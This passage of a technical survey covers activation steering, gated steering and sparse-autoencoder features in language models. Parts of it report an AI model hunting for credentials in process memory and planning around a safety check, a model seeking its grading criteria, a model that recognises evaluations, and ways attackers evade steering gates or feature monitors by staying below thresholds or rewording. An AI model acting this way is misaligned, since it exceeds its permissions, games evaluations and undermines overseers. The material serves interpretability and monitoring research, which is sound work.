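Here $\Phi_{k,j}$ is the product of the matrices $A - K$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$, and equals the identity when $j = k$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is the error from using an average path that no prompt follows, and $L_i$ measures how strongly layer $i$ curves away from its linear approximation. In the example with $R = 1$, $A - K$ is 0.44 at the first layer and 0.6 at the second. The initial shortfall of 1 therefore shrinks to 0.26, and an unexpected error of 0.1 at the first layer shrinks to 0.06. If the layers and their corrections reduce deviations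 faster than new errors arise, the activation stays close to the path.

The bound holds only near the path, and only if the values of $L_i$ are right. The true values are unknown, so the team estimated them from the largest curvature in a sample of runs, and a new prompt could exceed those estimates. On Japanese and adversarial prompts, the estimated bound became looser, though the actual error stayed stable. The theorem assumes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the path, while the steering method corrects only the error it measures along one direction. Because the bound concerns activations, it doesn't limit how often the model writes something toxic or false.

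### Checking the next token

Another way to avoid excessive steering is to check its effect on the output. DIRECTER, which Kang and Kim (2026) introduce in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, does this at every token. It is meant for prompts with a task and a formatting instruction, such as solving a maths problem and giving the answer in a set format. It doesn't add a vector. Instead, it multiplies the cached attention keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, which changes how much weight later tokens give them. At each step, the server does the following:

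1. It runs the model without steering and notes the probability of the most likely token.
2. If the second most likely token is less than half as probable, it skips steering and uses the unsteered prediction.
3. Otherwise it runs the model again with steering in all layers.
4. It accepts the steered prediction if the new top token had at least half the probability of the old top token in the unsteered run.
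5. If not, it halves the number of steered layers, keeping those with the most influence on the model's activations, and tries again. When no layers are left, it uses the unsteered prediction.

Suppose that before steering, a letter could begin with "Dear" at 40%, "Hello" at 25% or "Yo" at 5%. If steering makes "Hello" the top token, the server accepts it, because 25% is more than half of 40%. It would reject "Yo" and try again, steering fewer layers. If "Dear" had 80% and "Hello" 10%, no other token could reach half of 80%, so the server wouldn't try steering.

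On a set of maths problems with formatting rules, Llama 3.1 8B followed the format 79% of the time without steering and solved 83% of the problems. With DIRECTER, it followed the format 99% of the time and solved 87%. With PASTA, an older method that steers at a fixed strength, it also followed the format 99% of the time but solved only 63%. Putting worked examples in the prompt did as well as DIRECTER on this test but worse on the others. DIRECTER raised the average score across three benchmarks from 70.0 to 76.5.

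Kang and Kim also tried their method at several fixed strengths, and all did worse than the adaptive version. Adding the check to PASTA and another older method improved both. DIRECTER's gain was small on some models, such as 0.3 points on Llama 3.2 1B. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to the instructions, because scaling the keys of random prompt tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one benchmark from 77.5% to 79.2%. The full method reached 81.8%.

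The check assumes that the unsteered model's probabilities are a good measure of what is plausible. That is reasonable for formatting, but a model with a malicious system prompt may give a lie a probability of 95%, and the server would then skip steering where it was needed. The check also looks only at the most likely token. Kang and Kim's method always outputs that token, but a server that samples at random could still pick an implausible one.

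### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues used their labelled answers to train a predictor called SteerBoost. It steers the model for the first six tokens of an answer, then runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the activations at several layers. The measurements include the size of the change and how closely it still points along the steering vector. An ensemble of decision trees then predicts whether the full answer will be under-steered, over-steered or successful. The first two tokens provide more than three quarters of the predictive information.

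For difference-of-means vectors, the predictor's reported macro-F1 score was about 0.8 on concepts from training and 0.72 on 30 new ones. This score combines precision and recall for each of the three outcomes (under-steered, successful and over-steered) and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. The predictor found 87 to 93% of over-steered answers. It was worst at recognising successful answers, mistaking 20 to 37% of them for under-steered ones.

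SteerBoost is accurate enough to speed up the search for a steering strength. It ranks all the candidate strengths for a prompt, and the search generates full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This search succeeded about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating 11% as many tokens. A more realistic comparison is with a simpler search that starts with the weakest strength and also stops at the first success. SteerBoost needed about 40% as many tokens as that search.

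Other measurements can rule out a poor vector before any steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies the logit lens to the steering direction and checks whether it favours the intended token. This measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well concepts could be steered in five models. It requires a target token, so it suits a topic better than a style such as formality.

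### When the gate is wrong

Because a gate is a detector, its mistakes lead to wrong answers from the model. The 16-point loss on MMLU under target steering came from such a mistake. The classifier had learned to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, but exam questions are neither. In Llama, many of their tokens fell below the boundary, so the server treated them as dishonest and moved them all the way to the distant target. Mirror steering used the same boundary but lost only about 3 points, because it barely moves tokens just below the boundary. A correction that grows with the measured error limits the harm from borderline mistakes, though mirror steering also restored less honesty on the honesty tests.

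The effect of a gate's errors also depends on whether it is applied once per answer or once per token. A per-answer gate that wrongly fires on 1% of harmless prompts steers those answers throughout, while the same error rate per token leaves a few wrongly steered tokens in almost every long answer. With a refusal vector, wrongly steering the whole answer is the worse error, because the user gets no answer. A gate can also fail to fire when it should, so an attacker who stays below the threshold gets the unsteered model.

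Gates therefore need the same tests as any other detector, including tests on hard negatives. Lee and colleagues used random everyday instructions as the harmless examples for their condition vector, so a vector built this way may respond to sensitive topics as well as to harmful requests. The calibration data for a gate like Herbster and colleagues' should include ordinary text unrelated to the property.

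The gate's readings also depend on which layer it reads. If that layer is below all the steered ones, steering can affect the readings only through text the model has already written. If the layer is higher, the gate also detects the effect of steering within the model, and may turn steering off because the correction worked, even though the model would return to its old behaviour without steering.

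## Reading and editing sparse features

Probes and steering vectors start from a property the developer has named. A sparse autoencoder first learns a dictionary of directions, and people then work out what each direction seems to represent. The dictionary may contain properties nobody thought to look for, but the developer has to check both what activates a direction and what happens when that activation is changed.

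### From neurons to a dictionary

Single MLP neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, as expected if many features share each neuron. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand. The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Most of the features they checked also did not closely match any single neuron in the earlier layers, since for 82% of them no such neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

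An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a value for each feature $i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature works like a linear probe for which nobody supplied a label. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these values:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Training minimises

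$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second, an L1 penalty on active features, leads the autoencoder to use few of them for each token. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could shrink the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions long.

The L1 penalty makes feature values too small. Suppose $d_i$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other active directions, and the activation has a component $r$ along it. This feature's share of the loss is $(r - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = r - \lambda/2$. Templeton and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ and scaled the activations so that their typical length would be 64 in a model of width 4,096. Each value would then be 2.5 too low.

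Other designs control the number of active features directly:

| Design | Values that stay above zero | Penalty during training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All positive ones | The sum of the values |
| JumpReLU with L0 | Those above a threshold learned for each feature | The number of active features |
| TopK | The $k$ largest for each token | None needed for sparsity |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch, $k$ per token on average | None needed for sparsity |

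Gemma Scope, an open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used this collection for steering. BatchTopK chooses features across the whole batch, so it can allow more for a complicated token than for a simple one. On a live server, this would make one user's readout depend on other users' requests, so the selection rule has to change after training.

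Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

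### What a readout contains

A live readout lists the active features and their values for each token. The open autoencoders in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) select 64 of 131,000 features. Each feature needs a label before anyone can use the list. Usually, a person or a language model writes the label after looking at the texts that activate the feature most.

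A feature's label is a guess, and further tests can change it. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python code, so it could have represented Python or typos. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. It responded to division by zero and other invalid operations too, so they labelled it "code error".

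They also had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on how well the text matched the feature's label. The team had picked these four because they were easy to interpret. Texts that activated a feature strongly nearly always matched its label. Weak activations were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. It is harder to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

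Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview includes readouts from a coding session. A user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model lacked the credentials for signing. It began to search for them, and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. These are some of the features that were active:

| What the model was doing | Labels of active features |
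|---|---|
| Inspecting system files that describe running programs | Security risks and data leaks |
| Continuing after an error | Persisting after failure, fallback method, changing approach |
| Making partial progress | Discovering a reward, as in "jackpot" |
| Proposing tools that copy a program's memory | Unsafe or risky code |

Anthropic concludes that the model represented its actions as risky, but finds no clear evidence that it considered them wrong. In another session, features for secrecy and evasion were active while the model planned how to get around a safety check. Natural-language descriptions of the same activations suggested that it regarded the workaround as legitimate. A feature label like "policy violation" can therefore identify the topic correctly but mislead readers about the model's intention.

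The same assessment also used features to monitor training transcripts on a large scale. An automated system flagged a transcript if a chosen feature's highest value was in the top 1% of a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying ones. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model looked for files with the grading criteria for its task, which it found. Anthropic didn't train the model on the feature values themselves.

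### Personal information at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a feature-based detector in commercial use since 2025. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove personal information from users' messages to its AI agents before any further processing. The detector runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the agent's main model and reads the residual stream after layer 12. An encoder turns each activation into values for 32,768 features, and an ensemble of decision trees classifies the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these. The system doesn't need the decoder because it only reads features.

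The team couldn't train on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained on synthetic ones. On Rakuten's English and Japanese traffic, the detector found more of the personal information than classifiers that read the raw activations, which lost much more accuracy between synthetic and real messages. This surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found no such advantage. The team suggests that the change from synthetic to real text was unusually large, and that a small dictionary may transfer better than a large one. In a separate test on English synthetic data alone, features did no better than raw activations.

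The detector reached an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when the team prompted it to find the personal information. The detector also cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, which performed comparably. A probe on Llama's raw activations would cost about the same as the detector, so the saving doesn't depend on the autoencoder. A much smaller fine-tuned language model, DeBERTa, matched the detector when only exact boundaries counted and found more items when partial matches counted too. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is better in some settings. Its main argument for the feature detector is that when Llama is already running, an operator can add detectors for other properties at almost no extra cost.

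### Changing one feature

A server could edit a feature by encoding the activation, changing one value, decoding, and passing the result to the next layer. But the decoder only approximates the original activation, so an autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance would lose the other 35% at every token, even if the operator changed no features.

Templeton and colleagues avoid this by adding back the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat x$. If $f$ is the feature's current value, $a$ the chosen value and $d$ the decoder direction, the decoder's output changes from $\hat x$ to $\hat x + (a - f)\,d$. Adding the error gives

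$$x' = \hat x + (a - f)\,d + (x - \hat x) = x + (a - f)\,d.$$

The rest of the reconstruction cancels out, so with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, the server needs only this feature's encoder weights and decoder direction. A TopK encoder still has to compute every feature's value to determine whether this one is among the largest.

For the earlier activation $x = (2, -1, 2)$, suppose a formality feature has direction $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and value 2.5, one other feature is active, and the decoder returns $\hat x = (1.5, -0.8, 2)$. The error is $x - \hat x = (0.5, -0.2, 0)$. To set formality to 6, the server adds $3.5\,d = (2.1, 0, 2.8)$ to $x$ and gets $x' = (4.1, -1, 4.8)$. Without the error term, it would get $(3.6, -0.8, 4.8)$, which also changes parts of the activation unrelated to formality.

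This edit is called clamping. The amount it adds along $d$ depends on the token, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same amount everywhere:

| Feature's value before the edit | Clamp to 6 | Clamp to 0 | Add a fixed $6d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| 2.5 | +3.5 | −2.5 | +6 |
| 8 | −2 | −8 | +6 |

Most features are inactive on most tokens. Clamping an inactive feature to 6 is the same as adding $6d$, so the two methods differ little when an operator amplifies a rare feature. They differ more when the operator suppresses a feature, because clamping it to zero changes only the tokens where it is active, while subtracting a fixed vector changes every token.

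Clamping to zero also differs from removing the component along $d$, because the encoder has its own weights. In the example, the component of $x$ along $d$ is 2.8 but the feature's value is 2.5, so clamping to zero leaves a component of 0.3.

Researchers also use "feature steering" for other edits. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise the feature's value by some amount instead of setting it, and omit the error term. Others add a multiple of $d$ at every token without running the autoencoder, which is ordinary activation addition with a vector from the dictionary. The same strength value can therefore describe different edits in different papers.

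### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues express the clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest value in the autoencoder's training data. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

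Other edits changed how the model handled code. With the "code error" feature at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real bug and gave the output the correct program would have produced. With a feature for addition at five times its maximum, the model described a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as adding them and gave the answer as 3.

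These demonstrations are evidence that the features affect behaviour in line with their labels, but Templeton and colleagues selected the examples, and some depended on the exact prompt. They usually had to set features to values beyond the range seen in ordinary text. They suspect this is because a feature normally appears together with related ones, while the edit changes only one. When they set a feature to 100 times its maximum, the model typically repeated a single token.

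### Side effects on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured the effects of steering on the same model more systematically. The team steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. At each strength, the model answered multiple-choice questions that test general knowledge, medical knowledge and bias. General knowledge scores held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

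Steering within the range changed the intended answers, but often changed others as well. The table shows the changes as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature steered | Effect related to its label | Effect on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
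| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers down 47% | Anti-immigration answers down from 25% to nearly 0% |

The immigration feature changed answers about immigration by only 3.9%, less than the anti-abortion feature did. A feature could also have the opposite of the expected effect. Amplifying "gender bias awareness" to reduce gender bias, for example, would raise the bias score. Anthropic explains that a feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active, and that such texts may discuss bias without being free of it.

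One feature gave more encouraging results. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the same questions. The estimates are noisy because the model answered each question only ten times. The edit also applied to the question's tokens, so it may have changed how the model understood the question. In a small additional test, prompting and steering had comparable side effects.

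### What activates a feature and what it changes

A feature's value depends on the encoder, while the effect of editing it depends on the decoder direction and on what the later layers do with it. Training the autoencoder doesn't guarantee that the value and the effect match. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues switched off active features and measured how the model's prediction changed. A feature's effect had a correlation of only 0.12 with its value, but 0.81 with its attribution, a gradient-based estimate of its contribution to the prediction. The most active features can therefore be poor choices for editing.

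Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. They apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction, which gives the 20 tokens it most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the favoured token that now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and probability $p$, the score is approximately

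$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p.$$

A feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" but an output score near zero. Amplifying it did nothing at first and then made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

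In both Gemma models tested, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and features in the last third mostly had high output scores. Features in the middle layers, where Anthropic ran its steering experiments, scored low on both. Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average number of favoured tokens in a short steered text from 0.5 or 0.6 to about 1. This evaluation is somewhat circular, since the output score and the success measure count the same tokens. Like other tests based on the logit lens, the output score may also reject features that represent a style or a character.

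Jørgensen and Hansen combine both criteria. They take feature labels from Stack Exchange rather than from a language model. Users of these question-and-answer websites tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen check how well the share of tokens on which a feature is active predicts each tag, discard features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best matches. They then choose a steering strength for each feature.

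A single feature may also cover only part of a concept, because autoencoders often split one concept into several similar features. Many methods therefore combine the 100 or more features that differ most between good and bad examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) found that adding more features helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed. Some sets made up of the top 50 features and 50 drawn at random from the next 100 did better than the top 100.

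Their own method starts with high-ranking features and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. It raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons across two models, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points and a maximum of 4.5. But a vector built from 100 features loses much of the appeal of a dictionary, because it is hard to tell from 100 labels what the vector will do.

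### Edits that explain misbehaviour

The most thorough way to choose a feature is to steer with many candidates and measure the behaviour itself. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this at OpenAI to explain why narrow bad training can corrupt a model generally. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, for instance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The search had four steps:

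1. Run an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose average value increased most.
3. Steer the original model with each of them and keep those that cause the most misbehaviour, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction and check that the misbehaviour decreases.

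Ten features remained. Adding the strongest, which the team named "toxic persona", caused misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. These effects are much better evidence of the feature's role than its label. However, few operators would accept subtraction as a repair, because it makes as many as a tenth of answers incoherent. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples is an alternative, and it completely removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

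Anthropic has edited features when auditing models before release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that in 2025 its researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests more often as training progressed, and that features related to evaluations became more active. Steering along those features and along ordinary contrastive vectors made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested. This can help auditors check whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test, although a model that no longer mentions a test may still recognise it.

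The 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview shows why auditors need to test an edit before trusting a feature's label. Researchers steered with the "unsafe and risky code" feature while generating new continuations of the session in which the model had searched for credentials. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching, as expected, and the model worked on the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused.

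In other situations, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, so a small increase makes the action more salient and a large one triggers caution. An operator who tested only one strength could draw the wrong conclusion about which way to steer. The tests also used earlier versions of the model, and the effects of individual features often changed during training. A feature edit that worked on one version therefore needs retesting on the next, even if the feature still responds to the same texts.

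## How sparse features compare with simpler directions and with neurons

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more computation than calculating a difference of means, and the builder must still label and test its features. If the builder can already name the property, this extra work is worthwhile only if a feature detects or steers it better than a direction calculated from labelled examples or a single neuron.

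### AxBench and the case against sparse features

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse features with prompting, fine-tuning, linear probes, differences of means and other methods. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and, in the main comparison, 500 concepts. The concepts were labels that a language model had written for features in the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders. A language model also wrote texts with and without each concept. The researchers trained the probes and vectors on these texts, but for the sparse autoencoder they used the feature that already had the label.

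The detection task was to score texts containing a concept above texts without it. The difference of means averaged an AUROC of 0.94, and the labelled features averaged 0.70. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the best feature for each concept, the average rose to 0.92. The dictionaries evidently contained good detectors for most concepts, but the automatic labels often didn't identify them.

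For steering, a language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, the scale Jin and colleagues later used for FLAS. Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA fine-tuning about 0.6, the difference of means 0.24 and the labelled features 0.17. Using the training texts to pick features did not improve steering, which fits Arad and colleagues' finding that the features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that produce it.

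In AxBench, Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. For detection, sparse autoencoders trailed the difference of means by a wide margin with automatic labels and by a small one with labelled data. For steering, the difference of means was hardly better than sparse autoencoder features, so the results also give reason to doubt that a plain steering vector can replace a prompt.

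### What the 2026 reply changed

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had not tested the features fairly. Their method labels features with Stack Exchange tags by searching the whole dictionary for the features that best match each tag, whereas AxBench started with a label and used the feature that came with it.

They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas by their account AxBench used one strength for every feature. For each feature, they tried 20 strengths from 100 to 575, with 20 instructions at each strength, which gave 400 answers. They used some of the answers to choose the strength and the others to score it.

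Testing every feature at the same steering strength can understate how well features work. Suppose ten features would each score 1.2 at their own best strength, but at the shared strength three score 1.2 and seven score 0. The average is then 0.36 instead of 1.2. Scores of 0 are realistic because a single zero rating makes an answer's whole score zero.

On Gemma 2 9B, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench for several of the eleven forums. They still did worse than prompting. The title's claim that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines" is therefore true of baselines such as the difference of means, but not of prompting, which is the simplest baseline.

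The team's further tests help explain the improvement. Autoencoders with few active features per token steered about as well as those with many, and filtering by output score helped only modestly. The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their old automatic labels, so better-worded labels can't be the whole explanation.

However, LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, while the features were scored on popular tags such as "baseball", so their scores are not directly comparable. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with AxBench's labels, which suggests that the tags are easier to steer toward. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that with the tags, the features scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept rating alone, which they had not done with AxBench's labels. That is decent evidence that the tags are more accurate labels, but it doesn't show how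 LoRA would score on them.

Some of the low scores in both studies may be due to errors by the language model that judged the answers. When the model being tested was steered with an "ornithology" feature and asked for the history of Walt Disney, it described him as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches. The judge gave this answer a concept score of 0. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and added a warning about excessive drinking, but the answer received an overall score of 1.5. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, though the trial found no clear bias toward any steering method.

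The two results don't really conflict, because AxBench and the reply measure different procedures. AxBench measures what happens when a builder starts with a concept and trusts an automatic label. The reply measures how well a dictionary's best-matched features can steer after a search over features and strengths. The bank that wants formal letters is in the same situation as the builder in AxBench, because it has to steer toward formality even if the dictionary has a better feature for another concept, such as baseball.

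A dictionary's main advantage is that it can be trained without labeled data, and the reply's method gives that up. Anyone with thousands of tagged posts could use them to train a probe or compute a difference of means. The selected features may steer better than such a vector, but a fair test would derive both from the same posts and tune their strengths equally carefully. The method has worked on only one model so far. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public autoencoders. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research, where a successful edit is good evidence that a feature's label is right.

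### Features that vanish when the text is reworded

Even a correctly labelled feature makes a poor detector if it responds to one phrasing but not another. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*ACTIVE BUDGET CAN KILL SENSITIVITY*, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features.

Suppose $k = 2$, so only the two highest-scoring features are active, and three features score 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 5.00, 2.99 and 3.02, the second feature drops to zero and the third becomes active, although each of their scores changed by only 0.02. In one real case with $k = 128$, a feature ranked 128th, 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase, it ranked 155th and became inactive.

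The team trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. The table averages over the dictionary sizes. A feature counts as "rare" if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample. A text counts as near the cutoff if less than 0.01 separates the last feature kept from the first one dropped.

| Active features allowed, $k$ | Rare features that stay active after a paraphrase | Texts near the cutoff |
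|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Dictionary size made almost no difference. In the largest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as $k$ rose, so choosing $k$ to minimize this error would have selected the setting with the least reliable rare features. Common features were much steadier, with at least 95% surviving. Distance to the cutoff largely explains the losses. Active features closest to the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

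To make features more stable, Huang and colleagues add a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their nearest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On texts they had not used to design it, the term raised the survival rate of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. It did not help on Gemma 2 9B, where the rate stayed near 64%. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, rare features were already over 90% stable.

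These rates may not apply directly to a live monitor. The team averaged token activations across each text before checking which features were active, while a monitor reads each token separately and can raise an alarm if any token activates the feature. A paraphrase may also remove a detail that a rare feature legitimately represents. The risk is still serious for a safety detector, because an attacker can reword a request as often as necessary. A builder can avoid the cutoff by thresholding the feature's encoder score before the TopK selection. The feature then works as an ordinary linear probe, and a small change in the score causes only a small change in the reading.

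### Features that change when the dictionary is retrained

A second autoencoder trained on the same model may not find the same features as the first. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used three language models and four autoencoder designs, and kept the other training settings the same.

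On the usual measures, the small runs generally came very close to the reference. This was true of reconstruction with 25 or 50 million tokens and, even with 5 million, of a test of whether one feature is enough to recognise a given concept. But most of the features themselves were different. When the team paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the reference and required a strict match, only 2% passed for Gemma 2 2B at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

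This is less of a problem for a running detector, because the server uses one fixed dictionary. It matters more when the builder retrains the dictionary, for instance after an update to the language model. Feature 4,112 will then be something else, and its old label, threshold and steering strength will be useless. This variation between dictionaries also weakens any claim that a feature is a real component of the model rather than one of many ways to divide up its activations. Automatic labels don't settle the question, because their accuracy at predicting a feature's activity didn't consistently improve with more training data.

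### One direction that distorts the scores

Some models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream, so a single direction can account for nearly all the variance in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this distorts both usual ways to judge a dictionary: the share of variance it explains and the damage from removing a feature.

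The distortion of explained variance follows from simple arithmetic. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w}.$$

In Qwen2.5 7B, one dominant direction accounts for all but about 0.11% of the variance, although most of the information about the text should lie outside that direction. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder missed 33% of the variance outside it but still explained 99.96% of the total, because the missed part was less than 0.04% of the total.

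Feature importance is distorted because an autoencoder can rebuild a large vector in many ways. For example, two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and values of 10 each exactly rebuild a dominant component of (16, 0), because their second coordinates cancel. If the first feature is removed, the model receives (8, −6). The −6 is an error in a part of the activation that the feature never represented, and it can do a lot of damage. The feature is therefore important by the usual measure, even though another training run could produce a different pair that rebuilds the same vector.

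In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan counted two features as counterparts if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A researcher who chooses features to study or edit by how much damage their removal does would therefore mostly choose features that another training run would not reproduce.

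The best remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and reduced the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by up to a third. An L1 penalty also makes the most important features easier to reproduce, although it makes feature values too small. In the example, the pair of features needs a total value of 20, while one feature pointing along (1, 0) needs only 16, so the penalty favours the single feature. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had counterparts for at least 95% of their top features in all eight models compared.

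Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary reproducible, since only 44 to 68% of all features had a counterpart even after the correction. Even before the correction, the Gemma 2 models were much less affected, with counterparts for about 90% of their top features. AxBench and the reply to it both used Gemma 2, so massive activations probably don't explain the poor scores there.

### The return to neurons

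Using a neuron requires no second network, but researchers had mostly given up on single neurons because many respond to inputs that are unrelated to each other. In November 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up too early.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied Qwen3.6 35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and found that the model depends mainly on strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers to zero raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used them to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.

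Random text is an easy comparison, though, because it contains few hard negatives. A description just precise enough to separate computer security from cooking recipes would pass the Goodfire test. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

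Consistent output from a neuron helps steering, which uses that output, more than it helps detection. A monitor that used the "John" neuron to find password cracking would still flag Bible study as well.

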